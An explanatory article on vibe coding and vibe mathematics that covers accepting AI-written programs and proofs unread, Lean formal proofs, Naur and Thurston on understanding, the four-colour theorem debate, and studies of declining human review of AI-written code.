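# Vibe coding and vibe mathematics: accepting AI-written programs and proofs without understanding them

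## What are vibe coding and vibe mathematics?

Vibe coding means telling an AI model what a program should do and accepting the code it writes without reading it. Vibe mathematics means asking a model to prove a statement, then relying on the proof or publishing it without following the argument. Both depend on language models, programs that learn from very large amounts of text to predict what comes next. Code and mathematics are text too, so a model that can continue an English paragraph can also continue a program or a proof.

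### Karpathy's post

The computer scientist Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, coined the term "vibe coding" in a post on X on 2 February 2025. The post drew about 4.5 million views, according to *Vibe Coding*, a review of the practice by Michels, Abu Ghazaleh and colleagues (2026). Karpathy described a kind of programming in which one could "forget that the code even exists". He was using Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI model, and mostly dictated his requests through a transcription program. Some requests were trivial, such as halving the padding on a sidebar, which he made because he was too lazy to look for the setting himself.

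In vibe coding, a person asks for a feature or a change, and the model proposes edits. The editor displays them as a diff, a listing of the lines added and removed. Karpathy accepted every diff and no longer read them. He then ran the program and pasted any error message back into the chat without comment, which usually fixed the error. If the model couldn't fix a bug, he worked around it or asked for random changes until it went away. The code grew until he couldn't follow it without spending a while reading it. He thought this was "not too bad for throwaway weekend projects".

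A person can prompt the AI, run the program and feed the errors back without knowing why the program works. They see only what appears on the screen and which errors turn up. In *Vibe Coding in Software Development*, Siddeeq, Waseem and colleagues (2026) reviewed 266 academic and practitioner sources and found this cycle in 98 of the 172 that dealt with workflows. Of 96 sources on how sessions unfold, 49 reported repeated rounds of patches that never converged.

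In Karpathy's version, the person still passed messages between the program and the model. An agent, which is a model that acts by itself over many steps, takes over that job. It reads the existing files, edits them, runs the program and tries again until it finishes or needs help. Willison (2026) considers the ability to run the code it writes the defining feature of a coding agent. The agent can therefore repeat this cycle many times before a person sees anything.

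An agent checks much of its work with tests, which run a program on a chosen input and compare the result with the expected one. A test of a sorting function might give it 3, 1, 2 and check that it returns 1, 2, 3. Somebody has to decide what the right answer is. A statement of what the program must do is called its specification. In vibe coding, the specification may be only the request typed into the chat, plus whatever the person had in mind but didn't write down.

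Programmers who share a code base usually submit each change as a pull request, which a colleague can read and comment on before anyone merges it into the common version. The colleague can also approve the change without reading it, and the merged program will be the same as if they had read it and then approved it.

### What the term covers

Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI tools, objected within weeks to people calling all AI-written code vibe coding. In an interview comment of early March, Willison (2025) said that if he had reviewed, tested and understood every line, he had only used the model as a typing assistant. In *Not all AI-assisted programming is vibe coding (but vibe coding rocks)*, Willison (2025) made this a working rule for serious software, saying he would add no code to a project unless he could explain to somebody else exactly what it did. On this view,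 the distinction depends on what the person accepting the code knows about it, regardless of who or what typed it.

Michels and colleagues adopt Willison's boundary. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) draws a slightly different one in its glossary entry *Vibe coding*, which excludes any code that a human has reviewed. The two rules give different results in a fairly common case, when someone reads through a change, sees nothing alarming and approves it, but could not explain it an hour later. OpenSSF would not call that vibe coding, while Willison's rule would keep the code out of the project.

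In a March 2025 reply to Willison, Karpathy wrote that he rarely went "full out vibe coding". More often, he still looked at the code, added complexity slowly and tried to learn how the pieces worked.

People began using the term more loosely almost immediately. In late March 2025, Fortune's *Silicon Valley CEO says vibe coding lets 10 engineers do the work* (2025) described vibe coding as a way for people who cannot code to make apps, although its headline was about professional engineers. Willison complained that people were using the term for any code written by a model, and blamed this on people not reading Karpathy's post to the end. In *Agentic Engineering*, Osmani (2026) called it a "suitcase term" that people used for everything from a weekend hack to a disciplined professional workflow.

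Several writers tried to preserve the strict meaning of "vibe coding" by giving careful work its own name. Willison's *Vibe engineering* (October 2025) proposed the phrase in its title. Karpathy preferred "agentic engineering" in a post of 4 February 2026, which gu-log's *Vibe Coding Turns One* (2026) reproduces. He wrote that professionals now write almost no code directly and instead direct and oversee agents, aiming to gain speed without giving up quality. *Sequoia Ascent 2026 summary* (Karpathy, 2026), a talk summary that he had a model write and then posted, contrasts the two by who benefits: vibe coding raises the floor, because almost anyone can now make software, and agentic engineering raises the ceiling for people who already could. Fowler (2026), in *Vibe Coding*, makes the same distinction but uses the term "agentic programming", and concedes that many people use "vibe coding"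 for both.

The confusion affects the research as well. To fit the literature they had, Siddeeq and colleagues settled on a minimum definition in which the person states what is wanted mainly in natural language and a model writes and revises the code. Their stricter form, which they trace to Karpathy, adds that the person reads little or none of the code line by line and accepts or rejects the result mainly by how it behaves. They could count a source as direct evidence on vibe coding however much of the code people reviewed. A figure for the speed or defects of "vibe coding" may therefore cover both people who read the code and people who don't, so it helps to check which group the researchers observed.

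### From every line to none

Programmers vary in how much AI-written code they read, from all of it to none, and one programmer may cover most of that range in a week. Willison's 2025 rule, at the careful end, requires programmers to read the code, test it and be able to explain it.

Many self-described vibe coders fall between ignoring the generated code and fully understanding it. In *Vibe coding*, Sarkar and Drosos (2025) found that programmers scanned the code quickly, spending less time on understanding each line and more on checking whether the result matched their expectations. Sarkar and Drosos speculate that this resembles the way people take in a picture as a whole before its parts. They also found that the work still required considerable expertise, especially when something looked wrong.

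Willison (2026), in *Vibe coding and agentic engineering are getting closer than I'd like*, reported that by May 2026 he himself no longer reviewed every line of AI-written code, even in production software that real users depend on. When he asks an agent for a routine component, such as one that runs a database query and returns the results, he expects it to be right. He has the agent add tests and documentation, and he reads the code only if a problem appears. He compares this to working in a large company, where nobody reads the source of another team's image-resizing service before using it. He is still somewhat uneasy with the comparison because an agent, unlike another team, has no reputation to lose.

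Karpathy's weekend loop involves even less oversight, since one person tries out one program without reading any of its code. The most extreme account that Michels and colleagues found is from the developer Peter Steinberger, who described running about a hundred agents at once on a single code base without reading their code or following the progress of individual tasks.

Vibe coding here means the lower part of this scale, where a person has a model write software and accepts the code based on how it runs, without reading or understanding it. Unexamined output is code or mathematics that no person has read closely enough to say how it works, whether or not it has passed automatic checks. This includes code that someone skimmed but could not explain. It also includes Willison's database component, even though an engineer with 25 years of experience requested it and tests cover it. A beginner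 who has worked through forty lines of a model's code and can explain them has not vibe coded those lines.

### Vibe proving

Programming and mathematics were natural places for people to start accepting AI work without understanding it. Developers improve models by having them practise on tasks that a computer can score, and Karpathy names both fields among those where such scoring is easiest. Mathematicians borrowed the word "vibe" within months, though at first they used it for something much less extreme than accepting proofs unread.

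Emily Riehl, a mathematician at Johns Hopkins University, wrote in August 2025 that she had been tempted to try "vibe proving". In Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad*, she described this as chatting with a model about a technical conjecture, as one might with a colleague. The arguments she got back were clearly written, and they tended to be correct on standard topics and subtly wrong at the edge of current research. Every model she asked made the same mistake in her own field, category theory. Each wrongly assumed that idempotents, operations that change nothing further when repeated, behave in weak infinite-dimensional categories as they do in ordinary ones. Riehl caught the error because she knew the field, and she ruled out trusting any model's proof that she could not verify herself. Because she checked the arguments, her approach would not count as "vibe" proving by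 Willison's standard.

What Riehl wanted from the models was a formal proof. An ordinary proof is prose mixed with symbols, written for a trained reader. Its author skips steps that such a reader can supply, and the proof succeeds if experts who work through it come away convinced. A formal proof skips nothing. It uses a language so precise that a computer can check whether each step follows from what came before. The software for writing and checking such proofs is a proof assistant, and the one mathematicians use most is Lean. A very small Lean proof looks like this:

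`theorem swap (a b : Nat) : a + b = b + a := Nat.add_comm a b`

The part before `:=` is the statement that two natural numbers give the same sum in either order. The part after it is the proof, which here only cites a fact already in Lean's files. Lean's kernel, a small core program, accepts or rejects the proof. Longer proofs draw on Mathlib, Lean's main library of definitions and theorems, which human experts vet.

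Riehl's article in Scientific American illustrates the benefit of formal proofs with a letter from a stranger who claims to have proved something. If the proof is in ordinary prose, she must spend hours on every line before she knows whether the conclusion holds. If it is in a formal language, a proof assistant can check the logic, and she only needs to understand the terms in the theorem's statement. As with a program's specification, somebody still has to read that statement and decide whether it matches what the author meant.

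A Lean proof is also code, so coding tools work on it. In September 2025, members of the Lean community started discussing how to get Cursor to write Lean proofs in a forum thread titled "Vibe Proving". The model writes a proof, Lean reports any errors, and the model tries again. This is the same loop Karpathy described, except that Lean checks the result. West (2025), one of the participants, thought the mathematics was less of a difficulty than giving the model the right information about Lean's syntax and commands. When a model translates ordinary mathematics into formal statements and proofs, mathematicians call it autoformalization.

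People then began to use the phrase for whole proofs found by a model. *ChatGPT can autonomously provide mathematical proofs*, an announcement from the Brussels university VUB, describes research on "vibe-proving" in which ChatGPT-5.2 independently proved a conjecture that the mathematicians Ran and Teng made in 2024. By March 2026, "vibe-proving" was in a radio headline. In that programme, Science Friday's *Could AI Make Mathematicians Obsolete* (2026), the mathematician Daniel Litt warned that such proofs would often be "vibe wrong" and that checking them was still hard work for a person.

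Litt had already seen what happens when nobody does that work. He had counted the papers posted to the main mathematics preprint server in September 2025 that mentioned the Hodge conjecture, a famous open problem with a million-dollar prize. As far as he could tell, eleven of the roughly twelve papers were AI-generated nonsense. He guessed that people had asked a model for a proof and posted whatever it produced. This was one expert's informal count for one unusually tempting problem, so it can't be used to estimate the rate in mathematics generally.

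On the same programme, Riehl said that if a model's proof is in ordinary language and too hard for people to understand, there is an argument for throwing it away and asking the model for a formal one. A formal proof can still be far too long for anyone to read. When the company Math Inc used AI to translate Maryna Viazovska's results on sphere packing into Lean, the translation was about 200,000 lines long. Vibe mathematics here means accepting or publishing a model's proof, whether in prose or in Lean, without understanding the argument.

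### Running a program and following a proof

People usually judge a program by running it and a proof by checking its steps. A vibe coder who never reads the code can still see whether the program works, but only in the cases somebody has tried. Karpathy recounts that when he built MenuGen, an app that adds pictures to restaurant menus, the agent matched payments to user accounts by e-mail address. A customer who used one address for both would have noticed nothing wrong, but a customer who paid with a different address could have lost the purchase. A test with a single address would not have revealed the problem.

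An ordinary proof has no equivalent of that first run. Mathematicians can sometimes test a theorem on examples, but this gives little evidence that the proof is correct, because a faulty argument can reach a true conclusion. Nothing crashes when a step is wrong. Until somebody checks the steps, the only reason to believe the proof is the reputation of the person or AI that produced it. Formal proofs are different because software such as Lean can check the steps, even if no person has read them.

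## What does it mean to understand a program or a proof?

Understanding a program or a proof can mean knowing that it is correct, following each step, seeing why it works, or being able to change it and reuse it elsewhere. People often have some of these four kinds of understanding without the others. For instance, a vibe coder may know that an app works without being able to follow its code or explain why it works.

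### The first n odd numbers

A sum from school mathematics shows the difference. 1 + 3 = 4, 1 + 3 + 5 = 9 and 1 + 3 + 5 + 7 = 16. These totals are all squares, so it looks as if the first n odd numbers always add up to n².

A short program can test this for every n up to a million, and it will find no exception. Someone who runs it has good reason to expect the rule to hold for every n, but doesn't quite know that it does, because some patterns in whole numbers fail only after a very long run of successes. The program also doesn't show why the totals are squares.

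A proof by induction shows that the first n odd numbers add up to n² for every n. The rule holds for n = 1, since 1 = 1². Suppose that the first n odd numbers add up to n². The next odd number is 2n + 1, and n² + 2n + 1 = (n + 1)². So the rule also holds for 2, then for 3, and so on for every whole number. A reader who checks each step knows that the rule always holds, but may still think it a coincidence, because the proof starts with n² already written down and only confirms it.

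A picture can remove the coincidence:

```
1 2 3 4
2 2 3 4
3 3 3 4
4 4 4 4
```

The grid contains one 1, three 2s, five 3s and seven 4s, and each new number forms an L-shaped layer around the square before it. Enlarging an n × n square takes n cells along one side, n along the other and one for the corner, for a total of 2n + 1, which is the next odd number, so the reader can now see why the totals are squares. The induction uses the same algebra, and a practised reader may have spotted the square there straight away, so what someone gets from a proof depends partly on the reader.

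The picture also helps with new problems, such as finding the sum of the first n even numbers. Someone who has only checked the induction must guess a formula before proving it. A reader who knows the picture can instead start from a 1 × 2 rectangle and wrap L-shaped layers of 4, 6 and 8 cells around it. The layers produce 2 × 3, 3 × 4 and 4 × 5 rectangles, so the sum is n(n + 1).

Code works the same way. A function that returns the sum of the first n odd numbers may consist of one line that multiplies n by n. It passes every test, and anyone can read it in a second. But a reader who has never seen the square can't say why a multiplication does the work of an addition, or what to change when a customer wants only the odd numbers from 101 to 199. (It is a 100 × 100 square with a 50 × 50 square cut out, which leaves 7,500.)

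Mathematicians usually mean more by "understand" than checking steps. Bourbaki, the collective pen name of a group of mostly French mathematicians, held that a reader who has only checked each deduction has not understood the proof. Kevin Buzzard, who did much to popularise Lean among mathematicians, told Fortune (2026) that to understand something is to "make it fit in your brain", well enough to reconstruct the result from the idea.

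### Naur on programs

In *Programming as Theory Building* (1985), the Danish computer scientist Peter Naur treated the ability to change a program as the most important part of understanding it. He argued that the main product of programming is the programmers' knowledge, which he called their theory of the program, and that the code and its documentation are secondary. He took the word "theory" from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle, who held that a person has a theory of an activity if they can do it well and also explain it, justify it and answer questions about it.

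A programmer with the theory can explain which part of the world each piece of the program corresponds to, justify why each piece is the way it is, and respond to a new demand with a change that fits the existing design. The payment bug in Karpathy's menu app shows why the link to the world matters, since matching payments to customers by e-mail address looks sensible to anyone who forgets that a customer may have two addresses.

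Naur's main evidence was a story about a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions a machine can run. Group A had written a good compiler, and group B wanted to extend it to a slightly larger language on a different computer. Group B received the annotated code, long written discussions of the design, and personal advice from group A. In several major cases, group B proposed additions that did not use facilities already in the compiler, even though the documentation discussed those facilities at length. These patches would have destroyed the design's power and simplicity. Members of group A spotted the problem at once and suggested simple solutions within the existing structure. Other programmers later took over group B's compiler without group A's help. About ten years on, the original structure was still visible, but the many additions had made it ineffective.

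He also described a system of about 200,000 lines for monitoring factories. The programmers who installed it and traced its faults had worked with it for years, and they relied almost entirely on what they knew and on the annotated code. Programmers at the customers' sites, who had full documentation, regularly got stuck on problems that the first group could easily solve.

Naur concluded that a program dies when the team that controls it and has its theory breaks up, even if the program still runs and produces useful results. Its death becomes visible when someone asks for a change and nobody can respond intelligently. He called rebuilding the theory from documentation alone "strictly impossible", and advised new teams to discard the old code and solve the problem afresh.

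By this standard, vibe-coded software is already dead when it first runs, because no person ever had its theory. This may go unnoticed for a long time, since an agent will respond to any request for a change. But Naur pointed out that programmers can usually make a change in many ways that all produce the right behaviour, including some that extend the design and others that are patches that weaken it. A person who judges only by behaviour can't tell which kind they have accepted, so the gap between the program and their understanding of it grows with each change. Later writers call this gap cognitive debt.

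Naur's two cases came from his own experience or from people directly involved, and he didn't compare teams. The cases support the claim that documentation often fails to convey a design, but not his claim that reviving a program's theory from documentation alone is "strictly impossible". Naur himself went on to make a weaker claim, that revival is costly and likely to produce a somewhat different theory. He also assumed that only people could hold a theory. An agent that explains a program and changes it in keeping with its design does part of what Naur meant by having a theory, although a person without the theory will struggle to judge whether the explanation is right.

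### Thurston on mathematics

The geometer William Thurston reached a similar view of his own field in his 1994 essay *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics*. He thought the question to start with was how mathematicians advance human understanding of mathematics, not how they prove theorems. He noted that people new to computers may print out the first 10,000 primes and then find that they wanted to understand something about primes rather than have a list.

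Thurston's main example was the derivative in calculus. A person can think of it as the slope of a tangent line, as speed at an instant, as the best straight-line approximation near a point, or as what a curve looks like under an increasingly powerful microscope. He listed seven such ways, including the formal definition, and saw no reason for the list to stop. He warned that the differences between them start to disappear once people translate their ideas into precise definitions. A student can therefore follow every step from the formal definition and still lack most of what a working mathematician knows about derivatives.

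As a graduate student, Thurston was suspicious when he noticed that mathematicians cited papers they hadn't read. But when he asked, they could give an explanation or send him to someone who could. He concluded that the knowledge was in the minds of a community, and that the documents supporting it "were not really primary". Naur had taken a similar view of a program's documentation. Thurston wrote in a 2010 post, reproduced in *W. P. Thurston and French mathematics* (2019), that mathematics "only exists in a living community of mathematicians".

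Such a community can see why a result should hold before anyone has followed each step. Thurston's example was Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which experts quickly came to believe based on its main ideas. But checking then exposed a serious gap, which Wiles and Richard Taylor did not close until 1994.

Thurston's more worrying example came from his own career. Early on, he proved a series of dramatic theorems about foliations, a topic in geometry, and published the most important ones in a conventional, forbidding style that assumed a lot of background. Within a couple of years, people were leaving the field and advising others to stay away because he was "cleaning it out", though he believed plenty of good questions remained. By the time he wrote the essay, he thought few mathematicians understood the subject nearly as well as experts once had. When he moved on to three-dimensional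 spaces, he worked much harder to explain his ideas, and sent notes to a mailing list that grew to about 1,200 people. This is one man's account, and the decline of foliations may have had other causes, but publishing correct theorems wasn't enough to keep people working on the subject.

Thurston was answering an article by Arthur Jaffe and Frank Quinn that criticised speculative mathematics and used his work as an example. *Mathematical Illustration* (2026) points out that people who quote his essay often forget this context. Jaffe and Quinn replied in *Response to comments on "Theoretical mathematics"* that he had described the understanding a teacher might want for students. They thought he had avoided the reliability of published research and the need for a proper written record. They had a point, since knowledge that exists only in a community is of little use to anyone who can't reach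 its members.

### The four-colour theorem

Mathematicians and philosophers had already argued over a proof that nobody could read in full, Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken's 1976 computer proof of the four-colour theorem. The theorem states that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no two regions with a common border have the same colour. Alfred Kempe had published an earlier proof in 1879, which stood for eleven years before Percy Heawood found a flaw in it.

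Appel and Haken's proof starts by supposing that some map needs five colours, and takes the smallest such map. They drew up a list of 1,834 configurations, which are small arrangements of neighbouring regions, and showed that this map must contain at least one of them. They then showed that each configuration is reducible, meaning that any map containing it needs only four colours if all smaller maps do. So the supposed map can't exist. According to *The Uses of Argument in Mathematics*, a person could verify by hand that the list was complete. The reducibility checks took more than a month of computer time.

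Many mathematicians were unhappy with the proof, for different reasons. Appel recalled that the audience at an early Berkeley talk about it split by age. People over forty couldn't believe that a proof by computer was correct, while people under forty couldn't believe that a proof with 700 pages of hand calculation was.

The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued in 1979 that the computer-assisted proof of the four-color theorem had brought experiment into mathematics. As Secco and Pereira (2017) reconstruct his argument in *Proofs Versus Experiments*, a traditional proof convinces people, can be surveyed by a person, and can be written out formally. Nobody could survey the four-color proof in a lifetime, so mathematicians had to rely on the computer. Their confidence in it rested on evidence about machines and programs, much like a chemist's confidence in a thermometer. Tymoczko concluded that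 the four-color theorem was the first that people knew from experience and not by reasoning alone.

The comparison with experiments is older than his paper. *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026) traces it to the mathematician Peter Swinnerton-Dyer, who in 1970 thought he should describe one of his own computer calculations "in the way one would describe an experiment". He wanted someone else to confirm the result by solving the problem with a different program on a different machine.

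Tymoczko's critics also disagreed with one another. Paul Teller thought Tymoczko had confused a proof with the checking of a proof. Teller argued that a good mathematician's proof is still a proof in the ordinary sense even if it is too complex for Teller to follow, and he saw no reason to treat a computer's proof differently. Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker accepted that the evidence was partly empirical but denied that this was new, because relying on any long calculation means trusting that whoever did it made no mistakes. Swart (1980) held that mathematical truths are independent of experience however people arrive at them, though he also proposed a new category between conjecture and theorem. Dag Prawitz later agreed with Tymoczko about how people know the theorem, but added that a computer's report of a proof can deserve more trust than a person's.

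Tyler Burge's 1998 reply is the most relevant to AI. A mathematician who remembers proving a lemma earlier in a proof carries on without first testing whether their memory is reliable. Burge argued that Appel and Haken could rely on their computer in the same way, because it carried out their own reasoning. Duede and Davey (2024), in *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity*, defend this view and explain that it requires the people involved to understand the program. Appel and Haken could in principle say what the machine was doing at any moment, even though they couldn't read everything it did.

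Language models fail that condition. Duede and Davey imagine a neural network that has learned from examples to recognise which graphs can be coloured with four colours, and has never been wrong. If it approved all of Appel and Haken's cases, nobody would know what procedure it had followed. They compare it to Burge's example of a genius whose explanations are too obscure for anyone to follow. A long record of being right gives people some reason to believe the genius, but Duede and Davey don't count that belief as mathematical knowledge. They think knowledge becomes possible again if a proof checker that people understand accepts the output. On their account, a model's unread prose proof is like the genius's, while a formally checked one is closer to Appel and Haken's.

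Thurston believed the controversy had little to do with doubts about correctness and reflected a wish to understand the proof. This oversimplifies a little, because some of the doubts were about errors. One contributor to *Responses to "Theoretical Mathematics"* noted that by 1981 Ulrich Schmidt, working independently, had checked about 40 percent of 400 key pages and corrected 15 errors, and asked whether the theorem now counted as proved in the usual sense. None of the errors was fatal. Other mathematicians found a simpler computer-assisted proof in 1997, and in 2005 the proof assistant Coq checked a formal version.

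The later history supports Thurston better, since people have known for fifty years that the four-colour theorem holds and have still wanted to know why. Cook (2026), in *A 50-year-old computer-assisted proof*, writes that everyone now accepts the theorem, but that no proof yet lets a reader see why four colours are enough. A new proof appeared in 2026, and according to Smithsonian Magazine's *The Four-Color Theorem Has Haunted Mathematicians for Decades* (2026), some experts still suspect that a short one exists.

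The argument started again after Levent Alpöge and the AI model Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, in November 2026. In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, De Toffoli and Duede want to reserve the word "proof" for something that people can share and learn from. This is compatible with Duede's earlier position, which was about knowing that a theorem is true. The choice of word doesn't affect whether the hypothesis is true or how many people can explain why.

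### How people come to believe a proof

In *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*, published the same year as Tymoczko's paper, the computer scientists De Millo, Lipton and Perlis (1979) attacked the idea of proving programs correct. They argued that a written proof does little by itself to make mathematicians believe a theorem. A mathematician first explains a new proof to colleagues, and drops it if nobody is convinced. Otherwise a draft circulates, referees read it, and a wider audience reads it after publication. Readers who believe the result put it in their own terms, generalise it, and use it in other work, where an error would probably cause trouble. Gauss's law of quadratic reciprocity has more than fifty proofs, and each adds to confidence in the result.

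The paper cites an estimate of 200,000 new theorems a year, most of which people ignore. Even close attention can fail to settle whether a proof is correct. An American and a Japanese group once published contradictory results about the same object. They exchanged proofs, and neither group could find a mistake in the other's. A third group then produced a proof that supported the American result, and the Japanese group went back to think the matter over.

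De Millo and colleagues thought that formal proofs about programs could never go through such a process, because they are long, shallow and too dull to read. They imagined a programmer who feeds in 300 lines of code and gets back a 20,000-line proof and the word "VERIFIED". The programmer would still not know how the program behaves outside its specification. They also pointed out that the specification of a classic algorithm may stay the same for centuries, while a working system's can change daily. The French national railway's payroll alone had more than 3,000 pay rates.

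Lipton (2019), in *A Polemical Overreach?*, recalls that when an editor chose the paper for a collection of classic papers, a colleague objected to its tone. De Millo and colleagues also predicted that no automatic verifier would ever print "VERIFIED" for a real program. Computers now check formal proofs ten times as long as the one they imagined, such as the translation of Viazovska's sphere-packing results. But they were right that hardly anyone would read such proofs. A theorem that people accept only because software has checked it does not go through the retelling and reuse they described, unless somebody goes back and does that work.

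Terence Tao, a Fields medallist, calls that work digesting a proof. In a talk at Stanford in May 2026, described in Panidapu's *A New Consciousness of Mathematics*, he divided work on a proof into generating it, verifying it and digesting it. Generating means finding an argument, and verifying means establishing that it is correct. Digesting means turning it into something people can learn from. Authors relate the argument to earlier work, point out which tools are new, and comment on where else they might help. Tao called this last stage "subjective and human-paced".

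A mathematician who finds a proof and writes it up digests much of it in the process. A model can produce a proof that nobody has digested. According to Tao, models tend to give a deep inequality about as much space as an obvious simplification, so a reader can't tell from the text which step matters. He described a hypothetical problem that a machine has solved and verified, but on which no expert can give a talk or answer questions. Mathematicians would then have something like the induction proof in the odd-numbers example, but for a far harder theorem and with no equivalent of the picture.

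Experts can sometimes digest a proof quickly. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture of Paul Erdős about how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. Mathematicians worked through the argument, and Will Sawin soon published a refinement with an explicit bound. In Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet*, the mathematician Thomas Bloom credited people with "discussing, digesting, and improving" the proof. But this was a famous problem, and it attracted experts willing to spend the time.

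### Compilers, libraries and theorems

One reply is that everyone already relies on things they don't understand. Programmers use compilers and libraries without reading their code, and mathematicians cite theorems without reading their proofs. Paulson (2023), in *When is a computer proof a proof?*, points out that mathematicians already trust tens of thousands of pages of other people's work, and asks why they shouldn't also trust some software. Willison makes the same point about code by comparing an agent to another team's image-resizing service.

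The reply is correct about individuals, since nobody understands everything they use. Thurston successfully used papers he hadn't read, but he could find someone who had read them. To compare familiar cases with AI output, it helps to ask whether some person understands each one, whether it has a stable specification, and whether it has its own track record.

| | Does some person understand it? | Stable specification? | Track record? |
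|---|---|---|---|
| Widely used compiler or library | Yes, its maintainers | Mostly, though rarely complete | Yes, across many users |
| Theorem cited from the literature | Usually, a few specialists | Yes, its statement | Yes, if others have built on it |
| Appel and Haken's proof | The method, but nobody has followed every case | Yes | Yes, fifty years and later confirmations |
| Neural network that plays chess | No | Yes, the rules of the game | Yes, its games |
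| Vibe-coded app | No | Often only the chat | Only its own use so far |
| Model's prose proof, unread | No | Yes, the theorem's statement | No |
| Model's formal proof, unread | No | Yes, if someone has checked the statement | The proof checker has one |

People can sometimes rely on a program without understanding why it works. Nesterov (2026), in *Can AI truly prove anything?*, observes that nobody can explain what insight a chess network uses to beat a grandmaster, yet people happily use such networks. De Millo and colleagues give an older example, the Reverse Cuthill-McKee algorithm, which programmers used for years because it outperformed the original version in practice, before anyone could prove why. In both cases people could see from many trials whether it worked, but an unread prose proof can't be tested that way.

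The comparison with compilers is the most common and probably the weakest. A programmer who never looks at the machine code has still written the source code, and the programming language's definition largely fixes what that code means. A request in English has no such definition, so the model has to settle whatever the request leaves open, as it did with the e-mail addresses. The person may never learn that a choice was made.

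A compiler also translates the programs of all its users, so when one user runs into an error, the maintainers can fix it for everybody. A vibe-coded app is new code that only its own users have tried. The model that wrote it has a track record, but with other programs, so the person relying on it is in much the same position as someone who trusts Burge's genius. That track record may be good enough for Willison's database component, which closely resembles code that models have written many times. It is weaker evidence for unusual work, as Riehl found when she asked models about her own field.

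## How much do people read, and what happens to their skills when they stop?

Experienced programmers generally read AI-written code when they know the subject well enough to judge it. They read less when the subject is new to them or when code arrives faster than they can review it. There is less evidence on how reading less affects their skills. In one randomised trial, programmers who used AI to work with an unfamiliar library learned less about it than those who worked alone, but the ones who asked the AI to explain things learned about as much.

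### Watching programmers work

Huang, Reyna and colleagues (2025), in *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control*, watched 13 programmers with 3 to 25 years of professional experience use agents on their own tasks for 45 minutes each. Nine of them carefully reviewed every change the agent made, for example by reading diffs, running tests or trying out the interface by hand. All nine were working within their expertise. When they found a problem, they told the agent to fix it or edited the code themselves.

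The other four had unfamiliar tasks. Three of them let the agent decide how to write the code and didn't necessarily read it. They closely monitored the agent's decisions and what the program did, and two of them refused to let it install extra packages. The fourth did the work himself and used the agent to explain a code base he didn't know. Three people are too few to establish a pattern, but one would be easy to explain, because unfamiliar code takes longer to read and the reader gets less out of it. Programmers may therefore read less of the code on unfamiliar tasks, where they are also least likely to recognise a mistake.

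Huang and colleagues also surveyed 99 experienced developers, found through AI-related projects on the code-hosting site GitHub. On average, these developers said they had to modify the agent's code about half the time, and 50 of them mentioned setting the design or its requirements themselves. The paper's title makes a claim about professionals in general, but the observations covered only 13 people, some of whom may have read more carefully than usual because a researcher was watching.

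Sarkar and Drosos studied recordings that programmers had already posted on YouTube and Twitch. They started with 35 videos of self-described vibe coding and chose five, about 8.5 hours in total, in which the programmer thought aloud through most of a project. One project was a site that took payments and was meant for international students applying for jobs. The programmers' trust in the AI depended on how their quick checks of the code went. One of them asked for an animated diagram, accepted a result that was "80% of the way" there, and then wanted to read the code to learn how it worked. The programmers were performing for an audience, and all of them could already program.

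Fawzy, Tahir and Blincoe (2025), in *Vibe Coding in Practice*, looked at a wider range of people, including some who couldn't program. They collected 518 accounts of vibe coding from 101 blog posts, forum threads and articles. Many of the people in these accounts skipped testing, used the code unchanged, or asked the AI to check its own work. Fawzy and colleagues warn that some people are building products they can't debug. They only included sources that showed vibe coding in action, for example with little or no review, and excluded experienced developers who checked the code critically, so their review can't show how common vibe coding is.

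### A company that doubled its output

Company records avoid some of these problems, because they show who approved each change. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at a mid-sized software company. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double merged pull requests per engineer within a year. Active developers had averaged about 21 pull requests a month in early 2025. By April 2026 they averaged 44, and the company labelled about 90% of all pull requests as AI-authored. The typical pull request also grew from 35 lines to 61, so developers had not simply split their work into smaller pieces.

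The number of pull requests roughly tripled, while the number of people reviewing them grew by half. The share reviewed by at least one person other than the author fell from 89% to 68%, and the share reviewed by an AI rose from about 19% to about 84%. The share that human reviewers commented on fell from about 39% to about 21%, while the share they approved without comment stayed at about half.

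These percentages understate the change because the total number of pull requests also grew. For every 100 pull requests in early 2025, there were about 310 in April 2026. Of these, the number with no human review rose about ninefold, from about 11 to about 100. People also did more reviewing than before, as the number that received a written comment rose from about 39 to about 65.

The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-authored pull request with a bug fix in the same repository than with a new feature. He and his colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. These results could mean that AI reviewers caught what people used to catch, or that the human reviews that no longer happened had rarely caught anything serious enough to reverse. Neither measure would detect a bug that nobody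 had noticed yet, or code that will be hard to change in two years.

Open-source projects show a smaller difference. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined pull requests from 224 organisations that work on AI. People reviewed about 80% of pull requests with no trace of AI use, and the rate for AI-written ones was typically about 8 percentage points lower. That gap disappeared after weighting by contributor, which suggests that a few very active contributors accounted for it. Among contributors the paper calls "fleet operators", the review rate fell from about 50% in early 2024, before agents were in use, to below 30%. The low starting rate means some of these people were already working with little review before they used agents.

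*Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) cites repository studies in which many agent-written pull requests received no human review, but also one in which AI-written code went through more rounds of review than human-written code. All these figures count formal reviews by a second person, so they leave out any reading the author did before submitting the code and may include approvals from reviewers who read none of it.

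None of these studies covers mathematicians, so they can't show how much of an AI-written proof a typical mathematician reads before citing or posting it. Riehl's refusal to trust proofs she couldn't verify and Litt's count of papers on the Hodge conjecture show that both careful and careless users exist, but not how many of each. The question is also harder to study in mathematics, because someone who downloads a preprint leaves no record of whether they read it, whereas a pull request at least has a record of who approved it.

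### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated system's output without checking it as carefully as usual. Suppose one AI-written change in fifty contains a serious mistake. A reviewer who approves all fifty without reading them will be right 49 times, and may not hear about the mistake for months. One who reads them all will find nothing wrong with nearly all of them. Both learn from experience that reading is rarely worth the trouble, even if the one mistake does enough harm to justify reading all fifty changes.

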